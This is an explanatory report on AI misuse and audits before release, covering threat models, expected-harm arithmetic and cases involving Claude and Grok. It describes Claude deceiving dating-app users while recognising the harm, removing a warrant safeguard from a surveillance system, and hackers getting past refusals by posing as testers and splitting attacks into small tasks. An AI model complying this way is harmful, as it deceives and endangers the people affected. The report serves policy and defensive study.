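# Misuse of capable AI systems and audits before deployment

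## What misuse is, how it is modelled, and what an audit can check

Misuse of AI is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. It includes voice-cloning fraud, computer intrusion, non-consensual sexual images, propaganda, and the help a system might give someone trying to build a biological or chemical weapon. Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Their knowledge of code, chemistry and biology is dual-use, meaning it is useful to both legitimate researchers and attackers, so a developer who removes it also removes much of what customers pay for.

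One proposed countermeasure is a check before deployment, in which independent experts would test the model or inspect the company that built it. Deployment, or release, means making a model available to anyone outside its developer. How much such a check would achieve depends on who misuses models and how much the models add to what those people could do without them, and much of this can't be known on the day of release.

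### Misuse, accident and loss of control

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks from wide deployment across society and the economy. Misuse differs from malfunction in intent. A system that imitates an executive's voice to help a fraudster obtain a bank transfer is doing what its user wants, whereas nobody intends a model to give a patient false medical information.

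Loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues classify as a malfunction, is harder to classify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it as advanced AI systems coming to operate outside human control, "with no clear path to regaining control", and adds that it may happen by accident or on purpose, since a person could deliberately release a highly autonomous system. A person who did this to cause harm would be misusing the system and causing a loss of control at once, because misuse depends on the person's purpose and loss of control on whether anyone can still stop the system. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which the South Korean company NAVER broadly sorts AI harms into only these two categories, which leaves no obvious place for ordinary accidents.

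Malfunctions occur in everyday use without anyone trying to cause them, whereas a misuser who is refused rephrases the request or opens a second account. A test for misuse therefore has to begin with assumptions about the misuser.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies who would cause harm, with what skill and resources, by which steps, and at which step AI would help. Developers' published threat models often lack detail. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies. Magic described someone with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months to spend and $1 million of computing power. Others wrote of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining those terms, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor. Two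 companies can therefore report on what looks like the same risk but have tested for quite different attackers.

Zhang describes the actor with a grid of six attributes: skill with AI systems, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has four or five tiers, which replace vague terms such as "well-resourced" with specifics such as a dollar amount. A complete threat model also needs the actor's aim, the steps involved, the step where the actor usually fails, and the harm.

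The two cases below, a novice and a state service, show how the parts fit together. The state service's resources are the top tiers of Zhang's grid. The novice's budget comes from Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025). *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* defines a novice as an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts only efforts of more than two weeks as attempts.

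| Part | Lone novice seeking a biological weapon | State service breaking into a power company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Mass casualties, out of ideology or grievance | Secrets, or the ability to cut the power on command |
| Skill | Types questions into a chatbot; little or no laboratory training | Career specialists who can also retrain a model |
| Resources | Works alone with public sources; under $30,000; weeks or months | More than 100 staff, own facilities, over $10 million, six months or longer |
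| Steps | Choose an agent, obtain materials, produce it, spread it | Study the target, get in, install tools, control them from outside, steal or sabotage |
| Step that usually defeats the actor | Production, which needs practised hands | Getting into a well-defended network and staying hidden there |
| Where a model would help | Explaining methods and diagnosing failed experiments | Finding software flaws and running more operations at once |
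| Harm | Possibly many deaths, in the rare case of success | Stolen secrets, or homes and hospitals without power |

Novices fail at production because much of laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and no written protocol fully conveys it. Zhang draws on a 2014 study by Ouagrham-Gormley, which identified tacit knowledge as a binding constraint on weapons programmes. A model that can work out from a description why an experiment went wrong might therefore help a novice, whereas one that only recites textbook facts would help very little.

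A state service already employs people who can carry out every step, so a model mostly helps it work faster and do more. It is also affected differently by safeguards, the measures that limit harmful use, such as refusals, classifiers that block requests, account checks and monitoring. A ban that would seriously hinder a lone amateur is probably a minor setback for an organisation that routinely creates false identities. Such an organisation can also use an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and which its developer cannot recall. A trial that recruits undergraduates as stand-in attackers therefore provides evidence about novices but almost none about state services.

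An audit can need quite different tests for actors of similar overall strength. Zhang compares a radicalised microbiology graduate, who knows the field but has little money and little skill with AI, to a gang of five criminals who use AI tools well but know little about their target. Both are "moderately capable", but the graduate would want help with planning, while the gang would want facts. A quiz on specialist knowledge would therefore miss most of what the graduate stands to gain.

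Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) classifies threats another way, by deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. Environment should be listed separately because the same attacker can do less with a model on a monitored online service than with the same model running on their own computer.

### The arithmetic of expected harm

To compare threats, or to judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost, analysts turn the threat model into a number. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use this product for each route to harm:

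expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

If each actor makes one attempt a year, the number of attempts per year equals the number of actors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) counts actors and attempts per actor separately, because an AI model might draw in new attackers or let existing ones attack more often.

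The model's own contribution is the difference between two such products:

added harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

N is the number of attempts, P is the chance of success, and h is the harm per success. The subscript 1 marks the world with the model, and 0 marks the world without it, where people still have other tools. Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with the AI system than with the best tools available without it. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing models, search engines and other tools already allow, though which baseline is fair is disputed.

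An attack in several steps succeeds only if every step does, so Anterola and colleagues calculate its chance of success by multiplying the chances of the steps, each conditional on the earlier ones having worked. For example, an attack in four steps with chances of 90%, 80%, 70% and 2% succeeds about 1% of the time. An AI model that makes the easiest step certain raises this only to 1.1%, while one that raises the hardest step from 2% to 3% raises it to 1.5%. The step that usually defeats the actor gets so much attention because it has the most room to improve. When there are alternative routes, only one has to work. An intruder who can get in either by a deceptive email or through a software flaw, with an independent 10% chance by each, gets in 19% of the time. If a defender closes one route, the intruder still has a 10% chance by the other.

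Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt the four-step attack. The model raises their success rate from 1.0% to 1.5%, or from ten successes to fifteen. At $1 million of damage per success, the five extra successes add $5 million of expected harm a year. If the developer adds a safeguard that removes 80% of the model's help, the gain shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1 percentage points and the success rate falls to 1.1%. That leaves the ten successes that would have happened without the model and one extra, which adds $1 million of expected harm a year.

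These results depend heavily on the numbers that the example held fixed. If another 200 people try because of the model's reputation, there are 18 successes without the safeguard, eight more than before the model existed. With the safeguard there are 13.2 on average, an excess of 3.2. This is over three times the earlier excess, although the safeguard works exactly as well. If free tools had already raised the success rate to 1.4%, the model without the safeguard would add one success instead of five.

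The estimated harm also depends on how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a service open to the public. The factor is below 1 for trusted access, where the developer offers a capability only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. It can exceed 1 for open weights, because users can remove the safeguards. Anterola and colleagues chose these factors by judgement and describe them as illustrations.

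### What a test before release can measure

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or of how well its safeguards hold. Clymer and colleagues work through a safety case, a structured argument that risk stays below a set level, for an imaginary developer, and they record where each number in it would come from. Applied to the example above, their division looks roughly like this:

| Term | Can testers measure it before release? | Where the figure comes from |
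| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts a year (1,000) | No | Crime records, intelligence, expert judgement |
| Success without the model (1.0%) | In part | Expert judgement, helped by people working on substitute tasks without the model |
| Success with the model (1.5%) | In part | Capability tests and trials on substitute tasks, then expert judgement |
| Share of the help that safeguards remove (80%) | In part | Hours that testers need to get past them, plus a judgement of attackers' patience |
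| Harm per success ($1 million) | No | Past incidents, expert judgement |

Researchers estimate the success rates from substitute tasks because nobody can run a real attack to measure them. In an uplift study, for instance, they give one group the model and another only the internet, and compare how the two perform.

The figure for safeguards is a percentage that applies only to a given actor, and it combines test results with expert estimates. Clymer and colleagues have a red team, people paid to defeat the safeguards, try to extract answers to a fixed set of harmful requests, and evaluators record how long this takes. If an attacker could complete Q requests a day without safeguards, r requests would take r/Q days. With safeguards, the same requests take r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time lost to evading the safeguards. Experts then estimate how long attackers would persist. If the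 safeguards add two months and most novices give up after one, the safeguards remove most of the help that novices would get from the AI system. The same delay would hardly matter to a state service.

The figure also changes after release, because many more people look for ways around the safeguards. One of them may publish a universal jailbreak, a trick that makes the model answer any request as if it had no safeguards. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testing to continue through deployment, with a month to correct any problem. In a simulation with illustrative settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold after such a jailbreak appeared, so a month was quick enough. They concede that a month would be too slow for harms an attacker can cause in days.

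The terms that no test can measure are also among the least certain. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts about one attack scenario and found that estimates of quantities (how many attackers, how many attempts, how much damage) varied far more than estimates of probabilities. In their models of nine scenarios, the AI of 2025 raised expected harm in seven, through all four factors. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Complaints to the FBI in 2024 totalled $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of that estimate. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too limited to support a number.

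Developers mostly avoid estimating risk and instead act on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law calls for stronger safeguards. Applying a threshold only requires testing the model. Murray and colleagues object that a company that never estimates risk cannot know how far its safeguards reduce it, or whether they are enough. The objection is sound, but their own results show that risk estimates are still rough.

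### Kinds of check, and what each can stop

People use "testing", "auditing" and "licensing" loosely, but whether a bad result has any consequence depends on which one is meant. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish evaluation, which is measurement or analysis, from verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true. In their audits, an independent party does both, using non-public information to examine a developer's systems and practices against stated standards. Bengio and colleagues define the term more broadly in their glossary, so that a company can audit itself. The narrower sense is more useful here because part of the worry is that developers want to launch early.

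Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model gives novices substantial help with a pathogen. If evaluation is the only check, the developer learns of the finding and decides for itself what to do. An auditor would also ask whether the finding crosses a threshold in the company's own policy and whether the company then did what it had promised to do. A reporting duty would require the company to tell a regulator or the public, but the company could still launch the model. A release gate is a rule that forbids deployment until somebody has completed a check or until the model has passed it. If the rule requires only completion, a model that fails the check can still be deployed. A licence is a permission that a public authority grants and can take away.

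A company can also set its own gate. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, an imaginary developer deploys a model only if its estimated risk falls below the threshold. Anterola and colleagues cite a count by the research group METR, which found conditions for halting deployment in nine of twelve published company policies. A company can rewrite its own policy, which it can't do with a legal gate.

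Checks have done some good even without the power to stop a release. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test frontier models before launch. CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, the two bodies have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. But the developers chose to make those fixes, so these cases are weak evidence of what happens when a fix would delay an important launch.

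An audit can examine a single model or the practices of the whole company. Testing a model shows only how it responds under the test's conditions, and failing to find danger is weaker evidence than finding it. Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing the whole company. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, staff can use it internally, and managers can press a safety team to sign off early, none of which shows up in the model's answers. An auditor of company practices reads governance records, interviews staff and examines security. In the example of the 80% safeguard, a model test measures how well the safeguard works during one week, while an audit of the company can establish whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts and repairs the safeguard when a new jailbreak appears.

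Testing a model before release and monitoring its use afterwards cannot replace each other, and how much each matters depends on how the model is released. Brundage and colleagues limit their scheme to models whose weights stay private. Once a developer publishes the weights, its monitoring and account checks no longer cover copies of the model, so it has to rely mostly on the test before release.

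### From the 2018 report to the licensing proposals of 2023

The idea of checking AI systems for risks before release predates the models it now applies to. In February 2018, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) surveyed how criminals, states and propagandists might use AI in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (Cussins, 2018) traces the 100-page report, by 26 authors at 14 institutions, to a two-day workshop in Oxford. The report's suggestions for further study included risk assessment before the publication of sensitive research and access to systems through a central licensing arrangement. Fraud and hacking with AI have since been documented. Large developers now commonly assess risks before release, and the twelve policies in Zhang's survey put this practice in writing.

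A year later, OpenAI released GPT-2, a program that generated text, in stages. In February 2019 it published a small version and held back the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, for fear that it would be used for fake news, impersonation and spam. It then published larger versions, ending with the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release gave OpenAI time to look for harm, but it could not withdraw the weights of any version once they were published. Developers now exercise the same caution mainly by restricting access to models they host themselves. Zhang notes, for example, that Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public because of its hacking ability.

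By 2023, the proposals had turned to legal requirements. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) called for outside experts to scrutinise frontier models and, more tentatively, for licences. A developer would need a licence to deploy a new frontier model widely, and would have to show that it met safety standards to keep the licence. Development might also require a licence, because a model could be stolen or leaked before release. The authors accepted that licensing might place a burden on developers of 2023 systems that was disproportionate to the danger, and proposed it only for models that could threaten public safety on a large scale.

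Outside scrutiny has become established, largely through voluntary tests by UK AISI and CAISI, but licensing has made much less progress. Zhang reviewed policy in the first half of 2026 and found that governments dealing with weapons and hacking risks had mostly required transparency, as California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act do, and had seldom required specific technical measures.

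## Hacking, fraud and propaganda run with Claude, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, bans users who break its rules and publishes reports on some of them. The reports describe real misuse in detail because the company can read what these users asked for. But Anthropic chooses which cases to publish, and outsiders can rarely check them.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

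In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code, a tool with which Claude writes and runs programs for a user. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

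A person began each attack by entering a target. Software the group had built then divided the attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. The copies looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the data they took. People stepped back in to decide whether Claude should move from looking to breaking in, use stolen passwords to go further, or take data away. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

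Anthropic estimates from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic does not define a unit of work, so the percentage is probably best read as "most of the hands-on work". Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The group's operators got round this by claiming to be employees of security firms who were testing a client's defences, and by giving Claude small jobs that each looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who had told Claude Code much the same thing earlier that year while stealing data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal then demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000.

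Security researchers complained that Anthropic had given them little to check. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Kevin Beaumont said the company had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces other organisations could use to search their own systems for the same intruder. He also said the techniques were off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but asked which tasks AI had actually sped up compared with standard tools. Daniel Card, another researcher, called the affair a "marketing stunt" in a post that heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reproduced.

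Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with partners. He agreed that people had done the hardest part, building the software that directed Claude. He also estimated that the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. His estimate is the closest thing to a measure of uplift in this case, but it doesn't answer Easterly's point because Klein was comparing the group to people working by hand. The fair comparison is with skilled people using ordinary automated tools.

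Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American model whose owner watches for abuse, and suspected that the hackers wanted to be seen. No direct evidence supports this suspicion. But why the group chose Claude matters for any proposal to control releases, because Anthropic would have hindered the group less by withholding Claude if the group could have used another model.

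### The study of 832 banned accounts

A single campaign can't show whether misuse is getting worse, so three Anthropic staff members compared accounts that the company had banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) included the 832 accounts whose records were detailed enough to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They counted 13,873 actions.

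Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three components: how threatening the actor seems, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the observed or possible impact. Risk formulas usually multiply their terms, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. The researchers chose addition because they wanted a warning even when one component was missing. A criminal who has built working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score, and so does a beginner who produces something dangerous by accident. Because the components are added, the score does not estimate expected harm. An account that scores 60 is more worrying than one that scores 30, but it will not necessarily do twice the damage.

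The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The paper acknowledges that better detection may explain part of the rise. As evidence of a real change, it cites a shift in requests from building malware to working inside a network the user had already entered. Requests for malware and similar tools fell by 12%, for example, while attempts to list the accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9%. These changes fit the paper's account but are small compared with the rise of 23 percentage points in the share of accounts at medium risk or higher.

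Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation between technical skill and risk (r = 0.28) after removing skill from the risk score so as not to compare it with itself. Skill was associated with roughly 8% of the variation in risk (r² ≈ 0.08). They conclude that AI lets less skilled people do dangerous things. That may well be right, but their sample would make skill look less important than it is in any case, because it leaves out unskilled people who did nothing harmful and so were never banned, and presumably some highly skilled and dangerous people who were never caught.

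The clearest mark of a high-risk account was lateral movement, which means going from one machine to another inside a breached network. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude for this, whereas 560 used it to develop malware. The 54 had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample. Part of this gap probably comes from the scoring method, because the score rises with the harm that the user asks for. The count may be low because few attackers wanted this help, or because Claude refused and Anthropic banned many of them before they got that far.

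GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 and used 30 catalogued techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference in scores to how the group chained techniques together with little human intervention, which the catalogue has no entry for.

The sample contains nobody who used a competitor's model or ran an open-weight model at home, and it leaves out banned accounts with thin records. Anthropic writes that the number of people using AI for hacking is growing, but a percentage of a selected sample cannot establish this. The company also has an interest in the findings, since they advertise both Claude's ability and its own vigilance in catching attackers. However, reports that criminals used Claude to extort hospitals are bad publicity, and the company does describe failures of its own safeguards. The details of particular cases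 therefore deserve more trust than the trend, which depends on a score that Anthropic designed and applied itself.

### Spies, thieves and a lone activist in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from hacking to pathogen research and weapons engineering. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse".

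One of these operations was a Russian espionage campaign whose methods match those of Midnight Blizzard, a group that researchers link to the Russian state. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, with a particular interest in military drones. The spies copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. They also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests connected with Ukraine. Microsoft had described this hotel method in July 2026, which gives some outside support to this part of Anthropic's account.

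Claude mainly added speed. Security products recognise malware that someone has seen before, so an attacker whose tools become known normally has to stop and rebuild them. The Russian group had AI agents check whether security products were catching its tools and rewrite any that were caught until they went undetected. People still chose the targets and adjusted the automated routines. The group already had the skill to get in and stay hidden, and Claude reduced the work of staying hidden.

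According to the same report, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to leak it, used Claude to search 1.8 million phone apps for access keys that developers had left inside. One affiliate broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same person then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which let the holder pose as a signed-in user, from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic states that AI agents did nearly all of this work. Another break-in went from one stolen key to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

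The affiliates also stole their victims' keys to AI services and used them to run further attacks, in one case for about three weeks. The victim paid the bill, and the traffic appeared to come from a legitimate customer. Identity checks do little to stop an attacker who has taken over the account of a customer who passed them.

The hacking cases Anthropic reported support the claim that one capable person can now do the work of a team. They give less support to Anthropic's broader conclusion, covered in CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, that the sophistication of an attack no longer reveals who is behind it. The best evidence for that conclusion is a French-speaking activist who, apparently alone and using only stolen keys, targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations and got inside at least 14. A Chinese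 group that included two undergraduates also used Claude to search for unknown flaws in network equipment and collected more than a dozen possible ones in a month. But one of the students had already interned at a security company, and ShinyHunters was carrying out large thefts before it had Claude's help. Anthropic also says that none of the hacking operations depended on a wholly new technique, and that people directed every step of several of the worst.

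Surveillance agencies saved labour in the same way. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude in place of an engineering team to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's intelligence service. At his request, Claude removed the step that required a warrant before the system compiled a dossier on a phone number. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not affect the finished system, which runs on the agency's own computers with a locally installed model.

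### Fake companions and fake newsrooms

The fraud case required no more technical skill than ordinary app development. A studio in China built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with invented people whose messages Claude wrote. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found over 4,700 of these personas talking with at least 25,000 users and sending them about 2.36 million messages. Users paid to keep talking, and the studio told them that everyone was human. To make this believable, it included one real, paid worker for every three personas to handle video calls.

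Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. The studio's instructions looked like those of a legitimate role-play or companion app, and the conversations did not reveal the payments. In a few exchanges, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but carried on.

The propaganda operation was also large in scale but much less successful. Anthropic traced about 70 false news websites to a French advertising agency, which used Claude to write articles and to rewrite real ones with a political slant, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and the agency promoted them with more than 250 fake accounts on X. Hardly anyone outside the network responded. Anthropic found that, of the nine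 influence operations in the report, those that already had a broadcaster, such as Russian state media, reached the widest real audiences.

Two experiments from 2026 help to explain this, although they seem at first to contradict each other. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who persuade competitively or professionally. Paid participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. The models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

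Coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a model wrote 294 almost at once. When the researchers held the models to human speed and length, the models only tied with the coached debaters. The models' advantage therefore seems to come from the number of factual claims they can fit into a conversation. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants were bad at telling them apart.

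In another of their experiments, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A model raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with the neutral chat, and professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Four and a half months after the charity conversations, they could not detect any effect on giving.

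Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For some of these voters, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the voter's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. After eight weeks, this had shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant amount. On a yes-or-no question, the estimated shift was about one percentage point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points on the yes-or-no question.

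The paper's main explanation is that the opportunity rarely arose. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, 40% of the people in the secret-persuasion group never saw the subject mentioned. But this can't be the whole explanation, because even if the effect fell entirely on the 60% who did see it, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations per person, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is evidently much weaker than a sustained argument. The comparison also slightly overstates the open conversation's advantage, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately, before it could fade.

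Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much a conversation changes people's minds, while Velez and colleagues measured how rarely such conversations happen on their own. The danger is greatest where the target has a reason to keep talking. A dating app provides that reason and a false news site doesn't, so the results of Hackenburg and colleagues are more alarming for fraud than for elections. However, neither experiment tested a romance scam, and a company that shifted a whole electorate by one point could still decide a close vote.

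### What a check before release would have shown

A test of hacking ability would have found a lot of it, and Anthropic had already run such tests. When Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002, it wrote that its evaluations had shown AI models' cyber capabilities doubling in six months. It released the models anyway, arguing that defenders need the same abilities. An auditor with the same results would have had to decide whether that argument justified release, and in 2025 there was little evidence of harm to weigh against it.

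An audit of only Anthropic's most capable models would have missed the ones that hackers used in 2026. The hackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which were generally available. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. This suggests that the safeguards push attackers towards weaker models, although some misuse may have gone undetected.

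Testing the safeguards could have revealed more, depending on how the testers did it. In one of the Iranian cases, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but did worse when the same user broke the work into innocent-looking pieces. Testers who sent only openly malicious requests would have recorded a 90% refusal rate and been reassured. To find the weakness, they would have had to copy GTG-1002 by inventing a security firm, dividing an attack on a practice network into small tasks, and seeing how far Claude got before anyone noticed. Auditors had good reason to try this after the extortion case of August 2025.

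The result would have been hard to act on, because honest security testers send the same small jobs. If Claude refused them all, it would be useless to network defenders. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic now sends the riskier dual-use work through a trusted-access programme that verifies defenders. An audit in early 2025 might have led Anthropic to do this sooner, which would have made GTG-1002's work harder. The audit would probably not have stopped the release, and it would not have helped against thieves who use a verified customer's keys.

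The dating apps relied on Claude's ability to hold a pleasant conversation, which no developer would treat as a dangerous capability. A tester could have given Claude the studio's instruction never to admit to being automated, and Claude would very likely have obeyed. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the auditor's standard, since companion apps are a legitimate business and the fraud was in the advertising and billing.

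Persuasion is easier to test in advance. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models in survey experiments with 19,145 responses. They found that the models outperformed campaign advertisements and that Claude models were the most persuasive. A developer could run the same test before every release. But the test would measure persuasion in conversations that participants were paid to have, and the field experiment suggests that it would greatly overstate the effect of everyday use. It also would not have predicted the French agency's websites, whose articles any competent language model could have written.

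An audit of the company's monitoring would have come closer to identifying what went wrong. Anthropic admits that in one Chinese surveillance case Claude complied over many sessions without intervention, and that it found two of the influence operations only after outside tips. An auditor could measure how long such misuse lasts and press the company to shorten it. Faster bans would prevent much of the propaganda and surveillance, which goes on for months, but hacking leaves much less time. At one software company, the ShinyHunters affiliates went from first access to bulk theft in hours, so a monitoring team that reviewed its alerts the next morning would have been too late to stop them.

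## Sexualised images of real people made with Grok, 2026

Unlike the hackers who used Claude, users of Grok did not have to disguise what they were doing. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it also runs inside his social network X. Users there replied to photographs of women and girls with requests such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok replied publicly with an edited picture. Some users asked for sexual poses, and others asked for blood and bruises.

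Journalists had reported as early as May 2025 that Grok would make sexualised images of real people. The practice spread rapidly in the last days of December, and on 2 January 2026 Reuters counted 102 attempts in ten minutes to have Grok edit images of women to put them in bikinis.

The company then restricted the feature in stages, but each restriction left other ways to make the pictures. The first came on 9 January, according to The Independent, when X limited the feature to paying users. This applied only to Grok's public replies, and anyone could still use X's "Edit image" button or Grok's own website and app. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, but some users could still make such pictures later that month. By 19 March, xAI had limited image generation on the website and app to subscribers. Charging for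 access may have put off casual users, but subscribers could make the same pictures as before. In June, Wired reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

### Counting the images

The best-known estimate, about three million sexualised images in 11 days, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. According to The New York Times (2026), CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. It found that about 65% were sexualised and identified 101 sexualised images of children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH used AI to help classify the sample and counted 12,995 sexualised images. Scaled up to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in that period, the sample gives an estimate of 3,002,712 sexualised images,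 including more than 23,000 of children.

The larger figure has a 95% margin of sampling error of only about 30,000 images either way, because it comes from a random sample of 20,000. The estimate for children rests on 101 images, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes about age add to the uncertainty. If CCDH mistook one in every thousand sexualised adults for a child, 13 of the 101 images would actually show adults.

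Another analysis, of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, found only 30 that showed young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. At that rate, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000 such images. The samples cover different days and probably used different definitions, so the lower figure doesn't show that CCDH's is wrong. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users made at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The evidence doesn't support a claim that firm, because CCDH's figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, and not every sexualised picture of a child meets the legal definition of abuse material.

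The New York Times analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January. One AI model picked out images of women, a second judged whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The newspaper estimated a total of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, or about 200,000 a day. CCDH's figure works out at about 270,000 a day, but it includes men and children. A third analysis, covering 24 hours from 5 January, found 6,700 sexualised images an hour, or about 160,000 a day. Given their different definitions, these estimates are close enough to make a total of more than 100,000 a day credible.

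The counts by CCDH and the Times don't show how many people Grok's users victimised. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the requests, or determine who had consented. Some of the pictures presumably show invented people, or users who edited photographs of themselves. But both counts covered only images on X. Wired found far more graphic material on Grok's website and app, and the non-profit AI Forensics judged that almost 10% of 800 items recovered from there showed very young-looking people in sexual activity.

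### Many attempts, each of them easy

The actor in this threat model is anyone with an account and a photograph of somebody else. Unlike the studio behind the fraudulent dating apps, this person needs no staff, money or technical skill. They find a picture and type a sentence, and Grok generates the sexualised image. Usually nothing in this process stops them, and if Grok refuses, they have lost only a few seconds and can try again.

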